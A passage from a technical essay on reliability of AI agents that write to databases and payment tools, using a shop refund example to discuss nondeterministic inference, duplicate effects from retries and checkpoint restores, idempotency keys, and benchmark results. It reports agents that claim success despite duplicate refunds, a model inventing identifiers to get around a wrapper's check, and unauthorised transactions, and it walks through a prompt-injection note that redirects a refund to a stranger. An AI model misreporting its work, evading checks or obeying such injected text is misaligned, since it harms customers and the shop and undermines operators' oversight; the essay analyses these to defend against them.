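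A defender of the argument could reply that guards can lack facts too. A self-enforcing refund tool that consults only the order table would also overlook the €50 and approve the €80. If the shop has to connect the provider's records anyway, it could show them to the model instead. Wu and Gong's experiment does not settle this, because they compared models that had rules but no facts with a checker that had both. A model with the full facts would probably have committed fewer violations, but it could still ignore a restriction it had read. In some cases, the organisation may also not want the model to see the restricted information.

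## Updates that come out differently when run again

An update is nonrepeatable if the same request, on the same authoritative state, can produce a different write. Suppose the customer on order 812 writes, "The lamp came in pieces, I'd like my money back." The assistant might refund €30, the price of the lamp, in one run and the full remaining €70 in another. If the order is recent, neither amount breaks any of R1 to R5, so a guard that enforces only those rules would allow either refund.

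Suppose a system in state s receives a request r and makes a write w. Conventional business code usually computes w = f(r, s). With a model, w = f(r, s, h), where h is everything else that influences the output, such as random draws, server load, the model version and the rest of the prompt. The update is nonrepeatable if two values of h that can occur in practice give different writes for the same r and s.

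Database engineers use a similar term, nonrepeatable read, for a different problem. A transaction reads the refunded total on order 812 as €50, a clerk commits another €40 refund, and the same transaction reads the total again and gets €90. The state has changed between the two reads, and stricter isolation prevents this. A nonrepeatable update comes out differently even though the state is the same both times.

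Repeatability does not imply correctness either. A model that always refunds €80 on order 812 is perfectly repeatable and breaks R1 every time. It may also react strongly to small changes in wording. If "came in pieces" always leads to €30 and "arrived in pieces" always leads to €70, customers with the same complaint get different refunds from a deterministic model. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed a substantial share of the time when the researchers paraphrased or reordered the prompts.

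### Where the variation comes from

#### Sampling

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a support agent with four possible next tokens. At T = 1, looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.50 makes the agent look up the order, while a draw of 0.70 makes it escalate. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869, and at temperature zero the software normally just takes the most probable token.

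The draws come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a sampled run is therefore reproducible if the seed, the model, the context and the numerical environment are all the same.

#### Other requests in the same batch

The numerical environment is the difficult part to reproduce. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

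A model server processes requests from many users together in a batch because this is much faster. The routines that run on its graphics processors (GPUs), known as kernels, split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The number of other users sending requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores for order 812.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the once-common explanation that outputs vary because the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. The model's computation is deterministic given the whole batch, but a user controls only one request in the batch, so the output varies from that user's point of view.

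The rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a recipe in which "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so a tiny change reverses their order. All later tokens depend on the one chosen, so the rest of the text can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests with and without batching. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference the two texts diverged again almost immediately.

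Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect on a large model, Qwen3-235B. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

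This property, batch invariance, does not guarantee the same output on different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

#### Changes of model, prompt or context

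A provider may replace a model without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" output for identical requests, and it returns a fingerprint of its system so that customers can notice changes.

The shop also changes the model's input when somebody edits the prompt, adds a tool or updates the policy page that the assistant retrieves. If the prompt contains today's date, it changes daily, and R3 makes the date relevant. Hydari and Iqbal note that a rerun in such cases isn't really the same model call, even if the customer's message is the same. A seed cannot help here. To repeat the call, the shop would have to save the exact context that the model received.

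### The cost of repeatable output

Fixing the order of addition makes a server slower, because the kernels can no longer adapt to the batch. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model in 26 seconds with the default software. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the default. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In its hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

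A single request that needs repeatable output also slows down the whole batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens for the request, batched with whatever other requests are present.
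2. A verifier runs the same model over those tokens again, always in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it substitutes the verifier's token, discards the rest and continues from there.
4. It also replaces the model's stored intermediate results with the verifier's, since rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

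LLM-42 skips the check for requests that do not need repeatable output. When one request in 11 needed it, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed it, the system recomputed at most 11% of the tokens and was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in only one of eight workloads. Gond and colleagues tested one small model on one type of GPU. A team that uses a model through a provider's API can use neither method unless the provider offers it.

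### How disagreement accumulates

If a rerun makes the same choice as the original with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, then a run of 50 steps matches throughout with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

After 69 steps the probability is below one half. Real steps are not independent, because near-ties cluster in some requests and are absent from others. Runs that diverge can also produce the same result. For example, an agent may refund €30 whether it reads the policy or the order first.

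Differences also accumulated token by token in the Feynman texts. At the 103rd token, 99.2% of the 1,000 texts still matched. By the end, the most common text appeared only 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time.

It is less clear how often such differences change the data the model writes. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which final answers varied much less than the text around them, but also one in which accuracy on the same tests at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. A shop can find out by rerunning the assistant on saved requests and comparing the order numbers and amounts, not the wording.

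### What breaks when the model runs again

#### Rebuilding the state

A common way to recover a lost database is to load last night's backup and reapply a log of later events. If the log contains customers' messages and the model decides on each one again, the rebuilt database may record a refund of €70 for order 812, although the provider paid only €30. The rebuilt table then shows €120 refunded and nothing left to refund. It satisfies R1, but the next time the customer reports a broken item, the assistant will wrongly refuse to pay. Two copies of the database could come to differ in the same way if each ran its own model.

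#### Finding the cause of a fault

If a bad refund occurs in 1% of runs, a developer who reruns the case once will miss it 99% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead treats the outcome as a distribution. To test whether step k caused a bad refund, the software keeps the earlier steps as they were, lets the model choose step k again, and continues the run many times. If the bad refund becomes rarer, the choice at step k mattered.

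Redoing step k also redoes every step after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes reusing the original run's random draws for the later steps, which works only if the operator has recorded them. The two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs of an artificial four-step agent. Shah's always identified the tool call that carried out the decision, while Mahale's usually identified the earlier retrieval that had determined it. Mahale considers both answers defensible because the methods address different questions.

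#### Audit

An auditor who asks why the shop paid €70 cannot find out by sending the message to the model again. The model could give a different answer even if the record is true, or give the same answer for different reasons. Mahale argues that a replay is valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software, which the shop may have replaced by the time of the audit.

This is already a legal problem for some decisions. In the EU, people affected by certain high-risk uses of AI, such as credit assessments, have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. According to Mahale, the duty to build logging into those systems does not apply until 2 December 2027.

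#### Restoring a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save the agent's progress at checkpoints so it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but does not undo a payment. Developers therefore rely on the receiving service to recognise a repeated request, which works if the agent sends the same request again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a reference number it has just generated. The agent then crashes, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference number, the bank finds no earlier transfer under that number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. If Bob controls a service that the agent calls after paying, he can cause the crash on purpose.

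Zheng and colleagues tested restoring an agent from a checkpoint in a simulated bank. All 10 runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so it doesn't measure how often a crash at that point occurs. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

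A restored agent may also lose its record of using an approval. At the shop, an employee could get a manager's approval for a late refund, let the agent pay it, rewind the agent and use the same approval for another order. In the equivalent test by Zheng and colleagues, both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

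### Recording the decision and its effect

The remedy is to run the model once and save its output. Shah borrows the principle from debuggers that record a program's execution. The software stores every input that could vary, including the model's output, and on replay it runs the deterministic code with the stored values.

| What the shop records | Entry for order 812 | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
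| Context | The message, the order row, the full prompt, and the versions of the model and tools | Shows an auditor what information the model had |
| Model output | Refund €30 on order 812 | Replaces the call to the model |
| Effect | The provider's confirmation of the €30 payment | Replaces the payment |

With this log, the shop can rebuild its order table any number of times, and the refund will always be €80. This requires neither a seed nor batch-invariant kernels.

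A restored agent is harder to handle because it continues to make new decisions. ACRFence, which Zheng and colleagues have designed but not yet built, would compare each new call with the log. A second language model would make the comparison, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the call had the same purpose as a recorded one, the agent would receive the recorded response and the call would not be executed again. If the recipient or the amount differed, ACRFence would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the run. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

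Recording doesn't improve the model's decisions. If the model refunded €80 on order 812, each replay restores the same violation of R1. Recording also doesn't make the assistant consistent, so the next customer with a broken lamp may still get a different amount. The record is usable only up to the point where a developer changes something. To find out whether a new prompt would have prevented the €70 refund, the developer has to call the model again, and every later step may then differ from the log. Finally, the software can crash after the provider has paid but before it has saved the confirmation, in which case the log alone can't show whether the payment went through.

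### Should inference be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab calls it defeatist to accept numerical variation just because models are already probabilistic. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model represents a distribution of possible outputs and that reducing it to one output per prompt hides useful information. In their experiments, tests based on a single deterministic run underestimated both what models could do and how often they produced dangerous output. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote became less accurate when run deterministically. They add that determinism makes attacks more reliable, because a message that works once will work every time.

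But most of these objections apply to always choosing the most probable token, not to repeatability. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request and repeats the output exactly even when the temperature is above zero. A tester can run the same prompt with 1,000 seeds, see how the behaviour varies, and reproduce any bad result from its seed. Voting still works if each line of reasoning has its own seed. If the shop draws a new seed for each request and logs it, an attacker cannot count on a message working twice, but the shop can still reproduce the output.

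Joshi and colleagues grant that bit-for-bit repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. Hatta (2026) goes further in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, arguing that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so the only possible audit is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. The remaining disagreement is largely about cost and which property should be the default. Joshi and colleagues would prioritize a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning.

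For a refund, consistent meaning matters more than identical wording. Variation can be useful before the write. Suppose the shop samples ten readings of the customer's message, and six give €30 and four give €70. The split suggests the message is ambiguous, so the assistant can ask which items were broken before it pays anything.

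## Retries, duplicate effects and recovery after partial failure

Suppose the assistant decides to refund €30 for the broken lamp on order 812 and sends the call to the payment provider. No answer arrives within 30 seconds, so the tool reports a timeout. The assistant sends the call again and receives a confirmation. If the provider also paid the first time, the refunded total is now 50 + 30 + 30 = €110. R1 still holds because 110 ≤ 120, but refunding the same broken lamp twice violates R4. The log shows a timeout followed by a success, as it would after a harmless retry.

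### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout means only that no answer came back in time. The network may have dropped the request before it reached the provider, so no payment was made, or it may have dropped the provider's acknowledgement after the payment. The provider may also still have the request in a queue and pay shortly. The assistant can't tell these cases apart, because in each one it has sent a message and received no reply.

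*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three errors that can follow. If the assistant repeats the call, the customer may get two refunds. If it assumes success and closes the case, the customer may get none. If it tries to cancel the refund by charging the customer €30, it may reverse a payment that never happened. The outcome of a transaction shared between databases can also be uncertain, but the databases run a recovery protocol that eventually settles it. An outside tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays uncertain until the tool offers some way to resolve it.

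Engineers distinguish three guarantees for such calls:

- At-most-once: the sender never repeats a request, so the refund may not happen at all.
- At-least-once: the sender repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so the refund may happen several times.
- Exactly-once: the refund happens once, however many messages that takes.

R4 requires each action to take effect exactly once, but software that runs long jobs usually guarantees only that each step runs at least once. The reason is the crash already described, in which the software stops after the provider has paid but before saving the confirmation. As Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the scheduler then finds no record of completion, so it has to send the step again. Zheng and colleagues list reports of repeated charges after retries in the automation tool n8n and of emails sent twice by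 the agent framework CrewAI.

### Idempotency keys

Brooker (2014) knew of no good general solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists. The simplest practical remedy, he writes, is to make a task idempotent, so that it has the same effect however many times it runs. Marking order 812 as cancelled is idempotent, whereas a €30 refund pays the customer again each time it runs.

An idempotency key can prevent a retry from issuing the refund twice. The sender attaches the key to the call, and the provider stores it with the outcome. If another call arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored outcome and pays nothing. The table shows the final total refunded on order 812, which should be €80, for each way the first call could turn out.

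| Fate of the first call | No retry | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | €50 | €80 | €80 |
| The provider paid, but the acknowledgement got lost | €80 | €110 | €80 |
| The provider pays after the retry | €80 | €110 | €80 |

Whether a key prevents a duplicate payment depends on the provider's rules. Stripe, a payment company, returns an error if a repeated call has different parameters from the original, so if the assistant asked for €30 and then €70 under one key, it would not make a second payment. Stripe's keys can expire once they are at least 24 hours old, and a call that reuses an expired key counts as new. An agent that resumes a refund after a weekend could therefore pay twice even if it uses the original key.

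Jarmak adds that the provider must claim the key and begin the operation as one indivisible step. Otherwise two workers could both look up the key, find nothing and pay. The key also has to identify the right unit of work. A new key for every attempt would not prevent duplicate refunds, and a single key for each customer would block a legitimate refund for a second broken lamp.

### Why looking first is not enough

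An assistant without keys could check order 812 for refunds before retrying. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this method cannot guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once if there is no limit on how long the request can stay in flight.

Suppose the tool accepts no keys, and newly committed refunds take time λ to appear in the list. Suppose also that whenever the first request gets lost, the assistant completes the refund within time T after the timeout. Compare situation A, in which the first request never takes effect, with situation B, in which it takes effect at time δ after the timeout, where δ > T + λ.

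1. In A, the refund can only happen if the assistant sends the request again, so it does this within T.
2. In B, the first request has not yet taken effect at that point. Every lookup has returned the same result as in A.
3. The assistant can act only on what it observes, so it also sends the request again in B.
4. The provider pays for the new request, and at time δ it pays for the old one as well.

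For example, an assistant that always completes a lost refund within 10 minutes will pay twice if the original request spends 15 minutes in a queue, even if the list updates immediately. If the provider guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout, the assistant can wait Δ + λ before checking the list. Li notes that few providers document such a limit. The assistant can also hand the case to a person, but then it no longer completes every lost refund by itself.

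Li's second proposition is that an assistant can make a request take effect exactly once by resending it with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. This holds if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Every copy carries the same key, including a copy still in flight and one that the network delivers twice, so at most one has an effect. At least one does, because the assistant keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement. The argument assumes that the first attempt already carried the key, that the service doesn't forget the key too early, and that an acknowledgement eventually gets through.

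Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn these considerations into a rule for a single decision. Let W be the set of all histories compatible with what the assistant has observed and with the tool's documented guarantees. A retry is justified if

the retry carries a valid key for the same operation, or in every history in W the first attempt has ended without an effect.

An empty list of refunds doesn't satisfy the second condition, because W still contains the history in which the provider pays later. An unjustified retry can turn out well if the first request was lost, so Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from its outcome.

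### The LIMBO experiments

Li used LIMBO, a simulated company with six services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments, to measure how often agents duplicate effects. Agents work through twelve kinds of task, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance department. LIMBO introduces twelve kinds of fault, and a program grades each run against a ledger of every effect that occurred. A duplicate charge counts even if the agent later refunds it. The experiments covered 25,930 runs with nine models from five providers.

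Several faults are designed to look identical to the agent. In matched pairs of timeouts where only one of the two writes had taken effect, the agents' first actions agreed in 87% of pairs. Two independent runs of the same situation agreed in 82% of pairs, so the agents apparently had no hidden clue about whether the write had taken effect.

The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate effect. Under the original contract, only the billing service and one social media platform accept idempotency keys. Li then changed the tools to accept a key for every write that was not already idempotent, and tested four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

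| Fault | What the agent sees | Six frontier models, original contract | Four models, original contract | Four models, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The write takes effect, but the acknowledgement gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| The write takes effect, but the server reports an error | Server error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| The write takes effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 61% | 9% |
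| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 74% | 7% |

#### When the model matters

The frontier models handled lost acknowledgements almost perfectly because they checked whether a write had taken effect before repeating it. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, created duplicates in 18% of the runs with lost acknowledgements and 47% of the runs with a misleading server error. When a lookup could show whether the write had taken effect, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation that Li's statistical model explained.

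Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once, which also helped prevent duplicates. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could settle, and from 58% to 71% on requests still in flight. Anyone whose prompt doesn't mention duplicates may therefore see more of them than the table shows.

#### When the tool's contract matters

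For requests that were still in flight or that the network delivered twice, the tool's contract accounted for 81% of the explained variation and the model for 8%. Double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to investigate, and only a key sent in advance can prevent the duplicate.

In all 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute and then repeated a write that was still in flight, the agent created a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved lists that take two or three minutes to show new entries. The agents waited that long after the error, but the delay began only when the original request took effect.

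A lookup that misses recent writes can be worse than no lookup. Agents duplicated 28–31% of the non-idempotent writes they could look up, compared with 13% of the writes they couldn't. Without a lookup, frontier agents usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew whether the write had succeeded, whereas with a lookup they trusted the empty list it returned.

Offering keys on every write lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further help. Repeating a delayed request with its original key created no duplicates in 432 attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

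Li also compared keys with longer waits. When the delay was always 90 seconds and software waited 120 seconds before checking, the operation took effect exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even an hour's wait achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys that software attached automatically achieved it in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

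#### Reports of success

In 90% of the main experiment's 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A manager reading only the assistant's closing messages would have no reason to look for a second €30 refund.

LIMBO's services are simulated and Li chose the faults, so the percentages don't show how often a deployed agent would duplicate a payment. The 56% applies only to cases where a request has timed out but is still on its way. After registering the original plan, Li added the experiments with keys everywhere and with longer waits, and describes them as exploratory.

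### Checking before a retry

Many existing tools accept no keys, so developers have tried to enforce the lookup in software around the model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that intercepts each call:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key, in case the tool supports one.
2. If the tool clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on.
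3. If the result is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and runs a verifier, a read-only check that a developer has written for this action.
4. If the verifier returns True, the effect is already there and the wrapper reports success. If it returns False, the wrapper sends the call again with the same key. If it returns Unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again without sending anything.
5. When the wrapper has used up its attempts, it reports failure.

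The third value, Unknown, prevents the wrapper from treating missing evidence as evidence that nothing happened. If new refunds take two minutes to appear, an empty list after ten seconds should count as Unknown. The verifier must also look for the specific refund that was attempted. On order 812, a verifier that checks only whether a refund exists would find the earlier €50 refund and wrongly report that the €30 refund had gone through.

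Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks at three fault levels. The agent had to activate a customer account and send one welcome message in the first task, and record an invoice in the second. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The success rate on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Each setting had 25 runs, and four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant.

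The comparison favoured the wrapper because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, with duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with 28%. This suggests most of the benefit came from the check.

Li reproduced this method in LIMBO and found little benefit for models that already check before they retry. The operation took effect exactly once in 77% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs with or without the wrapper, while the rate for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash rose from 59% to 62%. Li's own, more elaborate wrapper raised the latter rate to 76%. But it made GPT-6 Sol worse on delayed requests, where duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. After the wrapper notified the model that it would check before any identical retry, the model asked the human operator less often. The wrapper's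 lookup also could not detect requests in flight.

Automatic retries with no check reduced the exactly-once rate the most. Many software libraries resend failed requests without notifying the program that uses them. In LIMBO, this lowered the rate from 72% to 50%, because the library had already repeated the write before the model received any sign of a problem. The upper limit for any software on the agent's side was 87%, measured in a test where the software could see every request in flight. It still couldn't stop the network from delivering a request twice when the request had no key.

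When a tool offers neither an idempotency key nor a reliable way to check whether an action took effect, Jarmak recommends stopping. The software records each irreversible action before attempting it and records the result afterwards. If it restarts and finds an action with no result, it asks a person to find out what happened. Jarmak tested this on a program that merges code changes, killing it just after it requested a merge. The ordinary version requested the merge again and reported success. The version with these safeguards requested it only once, alerted a person and marked the job as failed.

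### Recovery from ordinary programming errors

LIMBO's faults come from the network and the services, but agents can also interrupt their own work. Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls. If the program crashes on the third call, the effects of the first two remain. The agent then rewrites the program and runs it again, often repeating the calls that had already succeeded. In the shop, such a program might refund the €30, fail on a misspelled field while composing the confirmation email, and refund the €30 again when the agent runs the corrected version. The order table already shows the first refund before the second run, so the duplicate isn't caused by a missing acknowledgement.

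*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to use simulated everyday apps. In 13,988 runs, 1,897 programs failed after making at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the writes again.

Repeating a write does not always do harm, so Trofimov and Novikov examined a random sample of 200 cases. They replayed each run and compared copies of the database from before the failed program, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed a partial execution in 145 cases, and in 143 of these they could determine whether the recovery had caused harm, meaning a change the task did not allow. Two language models judged the cases independently, and one of the researchers reviewed all the harmful ones.

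Thirty of the 143 recoveries were harmful, and in all 30 the violation remained when the run ended. The sample was split equally between older models and models released in 2025 and 2026, although older models produced most of the recorded failures. After correcting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries are harmful, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

These figures come from a narrow mix of models. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for 77 of the 143 cases, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B accounted for another 56. Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app. The study shows that recovery can cause harm without any artificial fault, but it is weak evidence about how often current frontier models cause such harm.

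Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four deleted data unrelated to the task, for instance by emptying a shopping cart that the user had already filled. The other six made a wrong write for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, an error that limits every kind of guard. This mix explains why a simple detector found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries across the sampled cases. The detector raised an alarm when the agent's next program called the same function as a write that had already succeeded.

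### Who should assign the key?

An idempotency key works only if every attempt at one refund carries the same key and every other refund carries a different one. The model, a formula applied to the content of the call, or the shop's own code must therefore determine which attempts belong to the same refund.

#### The model

Models use keys well in simple conditions, as LIMBO showed, but they do not reliably preserve them. Liu and colleagues presented three OpenAI models with a timeout, the valid key and a clear description of what the key guaranteed. Some prompts also included a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The models answered without extended reasoning, and Liu and colleagues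 chose the misleading label as a stress test.

Trofimov and Novikov tested a stricter setup on 17 of their AppWorld cases. A wrapper required an identifier for each write and returned the stored result if the model reused an identifier. Six of the 17 recoveries were harmful without the wrapper, five with it, and seven when the software also blocked every attempt to write without it. There were too few cases for these differences to mean much. The wrapper failed because the model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a new identifier to an operation it had already completed. Even when the researchers supplied the identifiers for earlier calls and the wrapper reported a conflict, the model invented another identifier to get around it.

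#### The content of the call

The software could instead compute a key from the content of the call, so that two identical calls always get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked on the recorded runs. Depending on how strictly they compared the calls, this key would have caught all the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But it would also have treated at least 250 necessary writes as repeats. For example, an agent that had emptied a cart had to add the same product again before it could place the order.

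Refunds have the same problem. If a customer reports two broken lamps, the shop should make two identical refunds of €30 on order 812, and a content key would block one of them. Mansoor and colleagues include the approximate time in their key, which would let the second refund through if it came in a later time interval. But a retry in a later interval would also get a new key and could pay the same refund twice.

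#### The shop's code

The remaining option is for ordinary code to create the key before the model's first attempt and store it where neither a restart nor a rewritten program can change it. Li recommends this arrangement, in which the software keeps one key per intended action and replaces any key the model supplies on a retry. The provider still has to enforce the key, but it cannot create the key because it cannot tell a retry of the first refund from a refund for a second lamp.

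The shop also has to choose what the key stands for. One key per customer message would fail if a message reported two broken lamps, or if the customer wrote twice about the same lamp. A key for the damaged item, such as "order 812, lamp 1, damage refund", handles both cases. The model works out which lamp the customer means, and the code looks up or creates the key for that lamp. If the provider deletes keys after a day, the shop must keep its own permanent record of them and refuse a second refund under the same key.

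This arrangement requires tools that accept a key, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools, does little to encourage such tools. MCP lets a tool declare that repeating a call is safe, but this declaration supplies no key. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 publicly listed MCP tools and found that 26% carried none of the standard's four safety-related labels. A tool can still accept a key as an ordinary input, but developers then have to learn each tool's rules separately.

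## Instructions injected through data

An idempotency key ensures that the shop pays only once for a broken lamp, but it doesn't show who asked for the money. R5 requires the request to come from the order's owner, and an injected instruction can break R5 without breaking any other rule. An injected instruction is text in the model's input data that the model follows even though whoever wrote it has no authority over the system. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

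### A note on order 812

Suppose anyone who knows an order number can leave a delivery note on the shop's website. A stranger enters order number 812 and writes a note for the assistant instead of the courier. The stranger words it like an internal message from the shop and asks for the rest of the payment to be sent to a certain bank account. The refund tool accepts account numbers because some customers' cards have expired. On day 10, the owner of the order logs in and asks when a replacement lampshade will arrive.

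1. The assistant looks up order 812, and the software adds the order row and its notes to the model's context.
2. The model treats the stranger's note as an instruction and emits a refund call with order 812, €70 and the stranger's account.
3. The tool finds the order and calculates that 50 + 70 = 120 ≤ 120, so it accepts the call.
4. The provider pays the stranger, and the assistant tells the owner when the lampshade will arrive.

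The payment breaks only R5. R1 holds because the total is exactly €120, and R2 holds because the order exists. R3 doesn't apply on day 10, and the shop has not paid any request twice.

Checking the login session stops a stranger who writes to the assistant directly, but it doesn't stop the request in the note. The owner of order 812 is logged in, so the session matches the order. To reject the call, the tool would need information showing that the request came from the note and not from the owner's message.

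### Similar failures with different causes

In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, a careless program pastes a customer's text into a database command, and a character such as a quotation mark makes the database read the rest of the text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by escaping such characters, which marks them as ordinary text. Escaping works because the database's parser follows a fixed grammar. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* points out that language models have no equivalent remedy because they do not clearly separate code from data. Even if the shop's software escaped the stranger's note correctly and the database stored it safely, the note could still mislead the model.

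A legitimate user can also make a bad request. If the owner of order 812 asks for €80, the request satisfies R5, but granting it would break R1. The owner may also try to override the shop's prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this a direct injection, and calls an instruction hidden in third-party content an indirect one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) use one term for both in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The difference matters to the shop because proof that the owner wrote the text would show that the request satisfies R5, but not that it satisfies the other rules.

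Finally, the model may make an unauthorised write without any instruction to do so, and removing injected instructions would not prevent such errors. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

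### How an outsider borrows the assistant's authority

The attack on order 812 needs three conditions:

1. The model reads text that outsiders have written.
2. The model does not reliably treat that text as mere data.
3. The model can make writes that the outsiders could not make themselves.

Norm Hardy described the resulting problem in 1988 and named it the confused deputy. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy's remedy was to make the caller supply the permission with the file name. In the shop, the assistant is the deputy,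 and the stranger supplies an amount and an account number without permission to use them.

#### Can the shop keep outsiders' text away from the model?

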